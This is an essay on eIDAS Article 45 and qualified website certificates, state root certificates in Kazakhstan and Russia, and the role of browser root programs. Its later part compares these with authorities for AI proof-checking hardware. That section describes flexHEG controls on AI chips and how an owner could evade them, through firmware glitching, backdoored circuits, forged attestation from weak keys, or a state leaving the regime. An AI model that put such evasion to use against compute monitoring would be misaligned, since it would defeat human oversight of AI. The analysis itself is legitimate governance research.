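Article 45 of eIDAS, the EU's rules on electronic identity and signatures (*Regulation (EU) No 910/2014*, 2014), set requirements for the qualified website authentication certificate, or QWAC, which ties a domain to the legally registered person or company behind it. Only a qualified trust service provider may issue one. This is a firm or public body that a national supervisory body has approved and that appears on that country's trusted list. The 2014 article placed no duty on browsers.

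Browser makers gave QWACs no special treatment. They were already losing interest in showing owners' names, and in 2019 Chrome and Firefox moved the company name in EV certificates out of the address bar because users rarely noticed it. The name could also mislead users. The researcher Ian Carroll had registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and obtained an EV certificate that displayed the same name as the payment firm.

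In June 2021 the European Commission proposed requiring browsers to recognise QWACs. It argued that people should be able to find out who runs a website, with public authorities vouching for the answer. Supporters added that Europe should not leave this to a few foreign companies. Bundesdruckerei, the German state printer, whose subsidiary D-Trust issues QWACs, complained that browsers had refused to recognise them and worried about the browser makers' market power. It had a commercial interest, but its complaint was accurate, because a European CA could meet every legal requirement and still depend on browser makers in California to accept its certificates.

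In the autumn of 2023, as negotiators settled the text, hundreds of security researchers signed an open letter against it. They feared that browsers would have to accept CAs they had not vetted, could not add security requirements, and could not remove a bad CA without a government's consent. They warned that a member state could then use a CA under its influence to intercept traffic anywhere in the Union. An industry statement warned of roots that fell below established security standards, and OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, endorsed it in *Industry Joint Statement on Article 45 in the EU eIDAS Regulation* (2023). The Internet Society objected more narrowly, in *Supporting a Secure and Trustworthy Internet* (2023), that the text remained ambiguous even after the Commission and others had discussed their goals and concerns.

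The European Signature Dialog, an association of qualified certificate providers, responded by pointing out that Mozilla was the only browser maker to have signed the industry statement and that Firefox had just 3% of the market (ESD, 2023). Neither point bears on whether the objections were right, and Google's Chrome team published similar objections that month. Bundesdruckerei argued more convincingly that qualified providers already undergo a standardised, multi-level check, so browsers would not be accepting them blindly. But DigiNotar had also been an approved seller of qualified certificates, and its yearly audits against the European standard had not revealed its outdated servers.

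Dikshit (2025) reports in *EU Policies Meet Global Practices*, a study of the controversy, that some stakeholders dismissed the critics' arguments as disinformation. That was unfair, because whether the critics' fears were justified depended on the meaning of "recognise", which the draft left unclear.

### What the final text allows

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1183* requires browsers to recognise qualified website authentication certificates (QWACs) and to display the website owner's identity in a user-friendly way. It exempts small browser makers for their first five years. Under Article 45(1b), nobody may impose mandatory requirements on QWACs beyond those in the regulation.

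A new Article 45a limits what browser makers may do when they distrust one.

1. They may take precautionary measures only if they have substantiated concerns about a security breach or the loss of integrity of an identified certificate or set of certificates.
2. They must notify the Commission, the national supervisory body, the certificate's owner and its issuer in writing, without undue delay.
3. The supervisory body investigates. If it does not withdraw the certificate's qualified status, it must ask the browser maker to end the measures.

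The article sets no deadline for the investigation and does not spell out what happens if the browser maker refuses.

Read alone, these articles come close to what the researchers feared, but Recital 65, in the explanatory part of the regulation, supports a narrower reading. It says that recognizing a QWAC means not denying its authenticity for the sole purpose of linking a domain to its owner or confirming who the owner is, and that browser makers remain free to secure connections and check domains with whatever technology they consider most appropriate. Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but do not override its articles, so this freedom is less secure than it would be if Article 45 itself stated it.

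### Two certificates instead of one

Browser makers can use the freedom in the recital only if they can recognise a QWAC without relying on it for the connection. According to CCADB's *Qualified Website Authentication Certificates Interoperability*, they had already demonstrated a way to do this to the European side in March 2020, using a separate identity certificate and an unmodified browser. The ETSI committee that writes the QWAC standards objected that this certificate tied an identity only to a website, not to a particular secure channel.

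ETSI's February 2025 standard allows both designs (Ristić 2025, *QWAC Technical Details Emerge*). In the first, 1-QWAC, the site's ordinary certificate also carries the identity information, so its issuer must be in the browsers' root stores and follow their rules like any other CA. In the second, 2-QWAC, the site has an ordinary certificate for the connection and a separate QWAC for the identity. The site links the two with a small file, called a binding, which it signs with the QWAC's private key.

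Chromium (2025) contains code for the second design, which works in this order.

1. The browser connects and checks the ordinary certificate in the usual way. If that fails, it ignores the QWAC.
2. It looks in the site's response for a header that gives the location of the binding, which must be on the same site.
3. It downloads the file, waiting at most 15 seconds and accepting at most 100 kilobytes.
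4. It checks that the binding matches both the site's name and the ordinary certificate.

So a careless or dishonest qualified provider cannot make the browser accept a false connection. A false qualified certificate would only let an impostor display a false company name, and the impostor would still need an ordinary certificate from a CA in the browser's own store. The number of authorities that can endanger every site stays the same. If the law had instead forced browsers to add 50 more providers (an invented number) to their root stores, each with a 1% chance of failing in a year, the chance of at least one failure a year in the earlier example of 100 CAs would have risen from 63% to 78%.

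The extra work falls on website owners, who need two certificates and must make a new binding when the ordinary certificate changes, unless the binding already covers its replacement. Under the 47-day limit, they could have to do this about eight times a year. Ristić also warned that if different browsers support different designs, owners may have to maintain both. In his view, the first design would be simpler for everyone, but it would require every qualified provider to become a public CA, which many of them and the root programs do not want.

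A false 2-QWAC may also be harder to find than a false ordinary certificate. *eIDAS Implementing Act* (2025), a position paper from the German digital industry association Bitkom, suggested that QWACs should go into CT logs only once Europe has its own logging system and standards. Until then, a provider that certifies the wrong company might leave no public record of doing so, and Article 45(1b) makes it doubtful that browser makers could require one.

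### The rules and the browsers by late 2026

The Commission was due to name the technical standards by 21 May 2025 and did so almost seven months late. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025) applies from 6 January 2027, which gives providers time for audits. For certificates used in browsers, it adopts the ETSI standard that includes both designs. It lists other standards, which Bitkom had asked the Commission to protect, for certificates that banks and payment firms use between their servers. It also repeats that browser makers remain free to secure connections as they see fit.

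Firefox moved first, with a change in version 153 that Mozilla's bug tracker lists as *enable QWACs by default on desktop*. MDN's *Firefox 153 release notes for developers (Stable)* (2026) dates that version to 21 July 2026. The change did not cover Firefox for Android, though Mozilla's *qwacs ui for focus* shows that the smaller mobile browser Firefox Focus had gained a QWAC display in version 150. Mozilla had led the campaign against Article 45 three years earlier, but its *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) presented the change simply as preparation for the legal requirement.

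According to Chromium's code, users cannot turn the feature off in the browser's settings because "QWAC verification is required". The feature's presence in the code does not show that Google has switched it on in released versions of Chrome.

### How past removals would fare under Article 45a

Browser makers have not yet used the exception against a provider, and no court has interpreted it. To give some idea of its reach, the table applies it to earlier cases, assuming that each CA had been a qualified provider and that browsers wanted to stop showing its QWACs.

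| CA | What went wrong | Would the exception cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | an intruder signed false certificates | yes |
| eMudhra | anyone could compute its keys | yes |
| WoSign | it backdated certificates and hid a purchase | probably for the backdated certificates, doubtful for the purchase |
| Symantec | partners issued certificates without supervision | arguable for the partners' certificates, doubtful for the rest |
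| Entrust | it broke rules and missed deadlines for years | probably not |

The exception covers emergencies reasonably well because it lets browser makers act first and notify afterwards, so it would not have slowed the three-hour response to eMudhra. It fits badly where a CA has lost the root programs' confidence without a breach, as DarkMatter and TrustCor also did. A browser maker could still refuse such a CA's ordinary certificates under the recital, and the duty to display the CA's QWACs would then matter little.

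Entrust is a partial test case because it also issued QWACs. In its *D-Trust QWAC eIDAS FAQs*, it told customers that browsers would no longer accept its QWACs after the November 2024 cutoffs and that it would go back to reselling D-Trust's. Its payment certificates were unaffected because they don't rely on browsers. The new regulation was already in force, but the Commission had not yet named any standards. Private companies had decided to stop accepting Entrust's qualified certificates in their browsers, and there is no sign that any supervisory body stopped them.

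In 2011, Mozilla briefly exempted some DigiNotar certificates because of an assurance that the Dutch government soon withdrew. In the third step of the Article 45a procedure, a supervisory body could be equally wrong and ask a browser maker to restore certificates that an intruder might have signed.

### Kazakhstan and Russia

Kazakhstan tried to intercept its citizens' traffic openly. In 2015 it announced a "national security certificate" and asked Mozilla, without success, to add a state root. In July 2019 internet providers began telling customers to install the root themselves. Devices in the network then impersonated sites such as Facebook and Google, using certificates made on the spot and signed under that root, and could read the traffic before passing it on to the real site. Browsers without the root showed a warning. Researchers found that the system targeted 37 domains, mostly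 social networks and communication services.

The government stopped the interception in August 2019, after about three weeks. Later that month Google, Mozilla and Apple blocked the root, so their browsers rejected it even on computers whose owners had installed it. When Kazakhstan tried again with a new root in December 2020, calling it a cybersecurity exercise, the same three companies and Microsoft blocked the new root within two weeks.

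Browsers normally accept a root that the user has added. In this case, the browser makers overruled both the Kazakh government and the user's apparent choice. The justification is that people who must install a root or lose access to their accounts haven't chosen it freely. But the browser makers decided for themselves when a user's consent is invalid, and Kazakh users had no say in that decision either.

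Russia created its state root in response to sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The sanctions led foreign CAs to stop serving many Russian organisations, and some revoked the certificates of sanctioned banks. In March the Russian digital ministry set up its own CA and offered free replacements. Sberbank, the country's largest bank, began moving to them that September. The main Western browsers show a warning for sites using these certificates unless the user has installed the state root, and Russian sites have urged people to install it or switch to a Russian browser.

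Yandex, which makes the most popular Russian browser, said it would accept the state's certificates only for sites on a published list. That limits misuse much as a name constraint does, provided nobody quietly extends the list. A user who installs the root in another browser has no such protection, because the ministry could sign a certificate for any site. Nobody had published evidence of interception with the Russian root when it appeared, so the case for blocking it was weaker than in Kazakhstan. Blocking it would also have cut people off from their banks.

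### Private discretion against state mandate

Public supervision has some advantages. A supervisory body acts under a published law, reports every year to the Commission, and makes decisions that a provider can generally challenge in court. A CA that Google removes has no such appeal, and Google doesn't always explain its reasons as fully as it did for Entrust.

The EU's scheme is weak because it has so many supervisors. Each member state oversees its own providers, and browsers must recognise all of them, so a user in Portugal depends on the least careful of 27 supervisors. Some of the providers are also state-owned. Fina was on Croatia's trusted list, and a stranger reading the logs discovered its false certificates. By contrast, there are only four main root programs. Each examines every CA it admits, and a CA accepted by one still has to satisfy the others.

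A root program that removes a CA unfairly takes away its business and makes its customers find another supplier, whereas people lose their privacy, and may never learn of it, if a government misuses a root that browsers must accept. Kazakhstan is the clearest example of government misuse, and private root programs stopped it because they were free to refuse. That is a strong reason to leave control of the connection with the browser makers, provided they remain willing to use it against powerful governments, including their own.

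The Russian case supports the European side of the argument because it showed that foreign CAs will cut off a country's websites when their own governments' sanctions require it. European governments approved of those sanctions, but they could reasonably ask what would happen if they became the target. QWACs would do little to protect them. In the two-certificate design, a site still needs an ordinary certificate from a CA that the American root programs accept, and without one the browser never checks the QWAC.

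## What an authority for AI proof-checking hardware would have to sign

A browser can confirm that a CA signed a certificate, but not that the CA checked who controlled the domain. Some AI researchers want the safety of AI systems to depend on a mathematical proof that anyone can recheck, which is stronger than a signature. Their proposals would still need an authority, because a proof about a program doesn't establish which chip is running it.

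### Programs that carry a proof

Proof-checking hardware builds on George Necula's 1998 thesis on proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a formal proof that it meets a stated specification. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes building the check into hardware. Suppose a specification requires that a program never send data to addresses outside a short list. The developer submits the program with a proof that it meets this requirement. The chip checks that each step of the proof follows from the ones before, and starts the program only if they all do. The paper calls the rule built into such a device a provable contract. A provable meta-contract is a rule for changing contracts, such as a voting procedure. The paper proposes using both in drones, DNA synthesisers and the graphics processors (GPUs) that run most AI.

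The scheme relies on proofs being hard to find and easy to check. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, but a checker for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, can be written in about 300 lines of Python. An AI could therefore write both the program and the proof, and people would need to understand only the specification and the checker. A chip could keep a record of the programs it has already checked, so it would need to check each one only once.

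*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides the task of guaranteeing an AI system's safety into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces the guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The paper ranks verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, through various kinds of testing to level 10, a proof short enough for a person to read. Only levels 8 to 10 count as strong guarantees, and some of these limit the probability of harm instead of ruling it out. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues also want proofs to extend down to the physical chip, because attackers have broken formally verified software by exploiting physical faults in the hardware it runs on.

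The main doubt is whether anyone can produce such proofs for the AI systems people use. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that language models look far too messy inside for easy verification. They expect most programs with proofs to be ordinary software that an AI writes or extracts from a trained neural network. A chip that required a full safety proof today would therefore reject every leading AI model. They answer that modest specifications are already worth having, such as a guarantee that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials. Such guarantees are a good reason to develop the method, but they fall far short of proving that a powerful AI system is safe.

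### What exists and what is only proposed

No maker appears to sell an accelerator (a chip specialised for AI) that requires a safety proof before it runs a program. The most detailed designs for something close to it are for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. The idea is Dalrymple's, and an early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), set it out. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a sealed enclosure that holds the AI chip and a small open-source "guarantee processor", which monitors the data and instructions going in and out. The processor could sign a statement that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train, without revealing the exact figure. It could also enforce a limit by stopping the chip.

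Dalrymple originally wanted the device to enforce agreed rules entirely by itself, so that no authority needed to know who owned it or where it was. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, concluded this was probably infeasible for early versions. Nothing on a chip reveals whether its user has malicious intent, and nobody can yet define many safety properties precisely enough for a machine to check. They also thought nobody could justify complete trust in a device before it had been widely used. Inspectors would have to visit the chips, so somebody must keep a register of owners and locations. Their report therefore gives as much space to chips that produce evidence for other people to judge as to chips that enforce rules.

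*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that adding the parts to all leading chip designs might take one to four years, and that older chips would then need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of the most advanced AI work. If makers had started when the report came out in April 2025, the change would be complete between late 2028 and early 2033. Fitting new parts to existing machines could be quicker. One candidate is the network card that connects each server to the others, since much of the data in a large training run passes through it.

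Newer work does not suggest that anyone has built the full system. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes flexHEGs as conceptual. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that AI chips still need research and development before regulators could rely on their existing security features, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) finds that most hardware cannot yet be fully governed through the chip itself. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, which argues for public research money, also treats the technology as something still to build.

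### Whom a proof lets people stop trusting

With a proof, nobody has to trust the developer, the AI that wrote the program or whoever found the proof. A company could send the program and proof to a rival to test with its own checker, and a false proof would fail. Website certificates can't be tested this way. DigiNotar's false certificates carried the same valid signatures as its real ones, so people needed outside information to tell them apart.

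But AI developers usually keep their programs secret, so most outsiders would receive only a chip's signed message that a proof had passed. Tegmark and Omohundro mention zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. These could let outsiders check a secret program's proof themselves, but they would still need evidence that the chip was running that program. The chip's message is useful only if somebody has truthfully signed three other statements.

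1. This key belongs to a genuine chip of this design. Otherwise an ordinary computer could send the same message.
2. This is the approved checker. A checker that somebody had altered to accept everything would also report a pass.
3. This is the specification that counts. A proof that a program meets an empty specification is valid and worthless.

The maker is the obvious signer of the first statement, since it puts the key into the chip.

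For the second, people can read a short checker line by line, but this does not show what a particular chip contains. Many chips accept only firmware (their built-in software) that carries the maker's signature. Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker with physical access can sometimes make a chip accept unsigned firmware by disturbing its power while it verifies the signature. An insider could also alter the circuit itself. Tegmark and Omohundro cite researchers who hid a back door in a single tiny component. Petrie and Aarne suggest scanning randomly chosen chips, or fitting three guarantee processors from different makers and following the majority.

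The third statement has no obvious signer. Dalrymple and colleagues say that society should ideally settle the acceptable level of risk through collective deliberation, while Tegmark and Omohundro want people to write the specification with help from AI. Neither paper names a body to do this. Someone must also approve the world model, because a proof holds only relative to it. If the model leaves out a way for the program to cause harm, the program can be dangerous even though the proof is correct.

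### Changing the rules after the chips are sold

Specifications and checkers will contain mistakes, so somebody must be able to replace them, and that person could also switch the protection off. Petrie and Aarne would have each chip accept an update only if at least k of n named parties had signed it. On the web, a false certificate from any one CA is enough to deceive a browser. Suppose instead that a chip needs signatures from three of five parties, and that each has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least three fail is

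10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001,

or about one in 100,000. If any one of the five could approve an update, it would be about 4.9%.

Under this arrangement, any three parties could also block an urgent repair by refusing to sign. Mozilla blocked eMudhra's intermediates within three hours partly because it needed nobody's permission. Petrie and Aarne would also let an update change the list of parties who approve later ones, so three of the five could vote out the other two. They consider making some rules impossible to change, but then nobody could fix a security flaw in those rules without the users' cooperation.

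An owner who dislikes an update might refuse to install it. One answer is to require a new licence at regular intervals, such as every three months, with each licence specifying the oldest version of the rules that may still run. A chip without a current licence stops working. Tegmark and Omohundro describe a similar supply of short-lived digital tokens and point out that whoever issues them could shut down every AI system that depends on them. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, concludes that whoever holds the licence-signing key is the governing authority. The key holder could be a regulator, an escrow agent or a group of representatives who must sign together. A root program has less power, because a website that browsers reject keeps running and its owner can still use it.

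### How a chip identifies itself today

Processors on sale already use a version of the first two statements. Their makers call the feature confidential computing. It lets a customer run a program on somebody else's machine with some assurance that the machine's operator cannot read or alter it. The customer relies on attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about its identity and the code it runs. A typical design works as follows.

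1. The maker fuses a private key into the chip at the factory and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, it checks the maker's signature on its firmware and computes a hash of what it has loaded.
3. The customer's software sends the chip a fresh random number.
4. The chip signs the hash and the number with a key that traces back to the fused one. The number prevents anyone from passing off an old reply as a new one.
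5. The customer's software checks the signature, follows the certificates up to the maker's root and compares the hash with a list of approved values.

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP do this for a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, as *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) explains. Nvidia's H100 matters more for AI because the protected area is on the accelerator, with keys Nvidia fuses in at manufacture. Standard formats are also available. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) refers to two specifications from the IETF, an internet standards body, and to Veraison, open-source software for checking attestations. In May 2026 the American standards agency NIST published a draft report on confidential computing in the cloud, *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026).

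Researchers have extracted attestation keys from processors of this kind. In 2025 Petrie and Aarne noted that Nvidia did not claim its version could withstand sophisticated physical tampering, and they thought states could probably defeat even the best enclosures available. Attestation also can establish only which program a chip loaded, so somebody else has to determine whether that program is safe.

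### The web's roles and their counterparts

Tegmark and Omohundro compare their scheme to the approval of new drugs by the FDA, the American regulator, except that hardware would enforce the result automatically. Dalrymple and colleagues refer to the safety standards for aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices. These papers and the flexHEG designs do not appear to compare their schemes to website CAs, so the pairs in the table are inferences from how the two systems work.

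| On the web | For proof-checking chips | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CA | maker whose root vouches for each chip's key | exists for confidential computing |
| Website | individual accelerator | exists, without proof checking |
| Domain control validation | the maker's own production records | exists, but outsiders cannot repeat it |
| Browser | software that checks a chip's attestation | exists, but not for safety proofs |
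| Root store | list of accepted makers or chip keys | each user keeps one or takes the maker's |
| Root program | body that decides which makers to accept | missing |
| CA/Browser Forum | body that agrees common rules for makers | missing |
| Auditor | inspectors who watch factories and take sample chips apart | proposed |
| CT log | public record of every chip key and approved checker | missing, though public key lists are proposed |
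| none | body that chooses the safety specification | missing |

The parts that exist are mostly what a company needs to sell secure computing to its customers. The missing parts would serve people who are not customers. On the web, browser makers did this work because they had users to protect and could refuse a certificate for them. The public has no comparable software between itself and a data centre.

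A public log would be especially useful. Petrie and Aarne report that Nvidia already supplies a table of chip keys for customers who check attestations offline. For agreements between states, they suggest that every party that monitors production should publish its own table, so that outsiders can compare them. A chip whose key was missing from even one table would look suspicious. Update signing is harder to monitor. A signature proves that a party signed an update, but Petrie and Aarne think that proving it did not sign another would need evidence from every device that holds its key. Chips could avoid this problem by rejecting any update missing from a public log, much as browsers reject certificates without SCTs.

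### One bad batch among 100,000 accelerators

Suppose a maker has sold 100,000 accelerators in ten batches of 10,000 (the numbers are invented). The maker's root has signed an intermediate certificate for each batch, and the intermediate's key has signed the certificate of every chip in the batch. A fault in the factory's software gives the chips in one batch private keys that anyone can compute, as happened to eMudhra's intermediates in 2025.

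Anyone could now pose as any of those 10,000 chips. An ordinary computer could run a forbidden program and sign a report that the proof had passed. The damage could also reach sound chips. In one of Petrie and Aarne's designs, each chip encrypts its outgoing data with a single session key and sends that key, itself encrypted, to every chip that needs to read the data. If one recipient has a weak key, an eavesdropper can recover the session key and read everything the sender encrypts with it, including data sent to sound chips.

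| Response | Weak chips still accepted | Sound chips refused |
|---|---|---|
| Block the batch | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse certificates issued after today | 10,000 | 0 |
| Remove the maker's root | 0 | 90,000 |

Blocking the batch is the best response if the fault is confined to it. Because the batch has its own intermediate certificate, one blocklist entry covers all 10,000 chips. If the maker had signed every chip directly with its root, the people checking attestations would have needed a complete list of the weak chips, as browser makers did for Comodo's nine certificates.

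If the weak key belonged to the batch's intermediate instead, an attacker could create certificates for any number of chips that never existed. The same block would still reject all of these certificates, but also those of 10,000 real chips whose own keys were sound. A published table of keys would let people accept only the real chips.

A cutoff date works badly here because the weak chips already have their certificates, which must last for years if the chips are to stay useful. A cutoff would only stop the maker from adding more chips. It suited the Entrust case because Entrust's existing certificates were mostly sound and soon expired. Combined with a block on the batch, a cutoff would make sense while inspectors examine the factory. Three-month licences would act more like short-lived certificates, since the issuer could refuse to renew them for the weak chips, which would all stop within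 three months.

Removing the root would make 90,000 sound chips useless for anyone who needs to prove what runs on them. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, the sound chips cost $2.7 billion and the weak batch another $300 million. Browsers removed Symantec's roots in stages so that sites had time to get certificates elsewhere. A similar schedule for chips might have to last three or four years, which is how long Petrie and Aarne expect an old generation to remain in use. A second authority could shorten this by inspecting the sound chips and signing their existing public keys, much as one CA cross-signs another. It couldn't help the weak chips if their keys are permanently fused in.

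Finding the weak batch would be easy if the public keys were published. If the fault were the same as eMudhra's, a program could calculate the 255 possible weak public keys and compare the keys of all 100,000 chips with them. Altered checkers would be much harder to find, because inspectors may have to destroy a chip to see whether it matches its design. If a whole batch of 10,000 had the wrong circuit, taking apart 44 chips at random would give a 99% chance of including at least one from that batch. If only 100 chips had been altered, inspectors would need to destroy about 4,500 for the same chance, at a cost of $135 million. Random sampling can therefore detect large-scale cheating, but not a few special chips made for a favoured customer.

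### Where the comparison breaks down

The largest difference from website certificates is that the owner of the chip may be the attacker. A bank wants its certificate to be sound, because a false one harms the bank and its customers. An AI developer who wants to run a forbidden program would benefit from a weak key and has no reason to report it. Certificate Transparency works partly because domain owners look for certificates they did not order, but chip owners might not want anyone to look. The owner also has the chip on site and has years to open it.

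Blocking is weaker against such an owner because a blocked accelerator still computes unless the design also makes it stop, for instance when its licence runs out. A website, by contrast, loses its visitors when browsers reject its certificate. Some flexHEG designs would erase the chip's keys or destroy the chip if its sensors detected tampering. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an attacker could deliberately trigger such a mechanism to disable someone else's machines.

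Chips are also too hard to replace every 47 days, which is how often website owners will have to renew their certificates from 2029. Keys that are not fused into the chip could be replaced more often, but whoever reissues them must first confirm that the chip is still genuine and intact, possibly in person.

Having few chip makers makes a failure less likely, but it also makes a failed maker harder to remove. If three makers each have a 1% chance of failing in a year, the chance of at least one failure is about 3%, against 63% for the 100 CAs in the earlier example. But a failed CA's customers can choose among dozens of others, while a maker with a large share of the world's accelerators might be nearly impossible to remove. Browser makers hesitated to remove Symantec even though its customers needed only new files. People who depended on a large chip maker would need new hardware, so they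 would have much more reason to overlook its mistakes.

States would also be parties to the arrangement, both as owners of chips and as judges of one another's. Petrie and colleagues suggest an international body that registers all powerful AI chips and monitors the factories that make them. They admit that a state able to produce its own chips could leave gradually by making ordinary ones, and that governments might see binding foreign rules as a violation of their sovereignty. In their simple model, an agreement holds if others detect cheating early enough that the cheater has at most a 75% chance of winning the race, the parties see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without coordination, and none of them values winning at much more than 1.5 times the existing balance of power. Governments may not weigh the risks this way.

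When browser makers blocked Kazakhstan's root certificate, the government had no browser of comparable reach to retaliate with. A state with its own chip industry could respond to a block by refusing the other side's chips, and could also claim that the reported fault was a pretext. Evidence that each side can check for itself, such as a weak public key in a published table, would be much harder to dismiss in this way than a report from one side's inspectors about an altered circuit.
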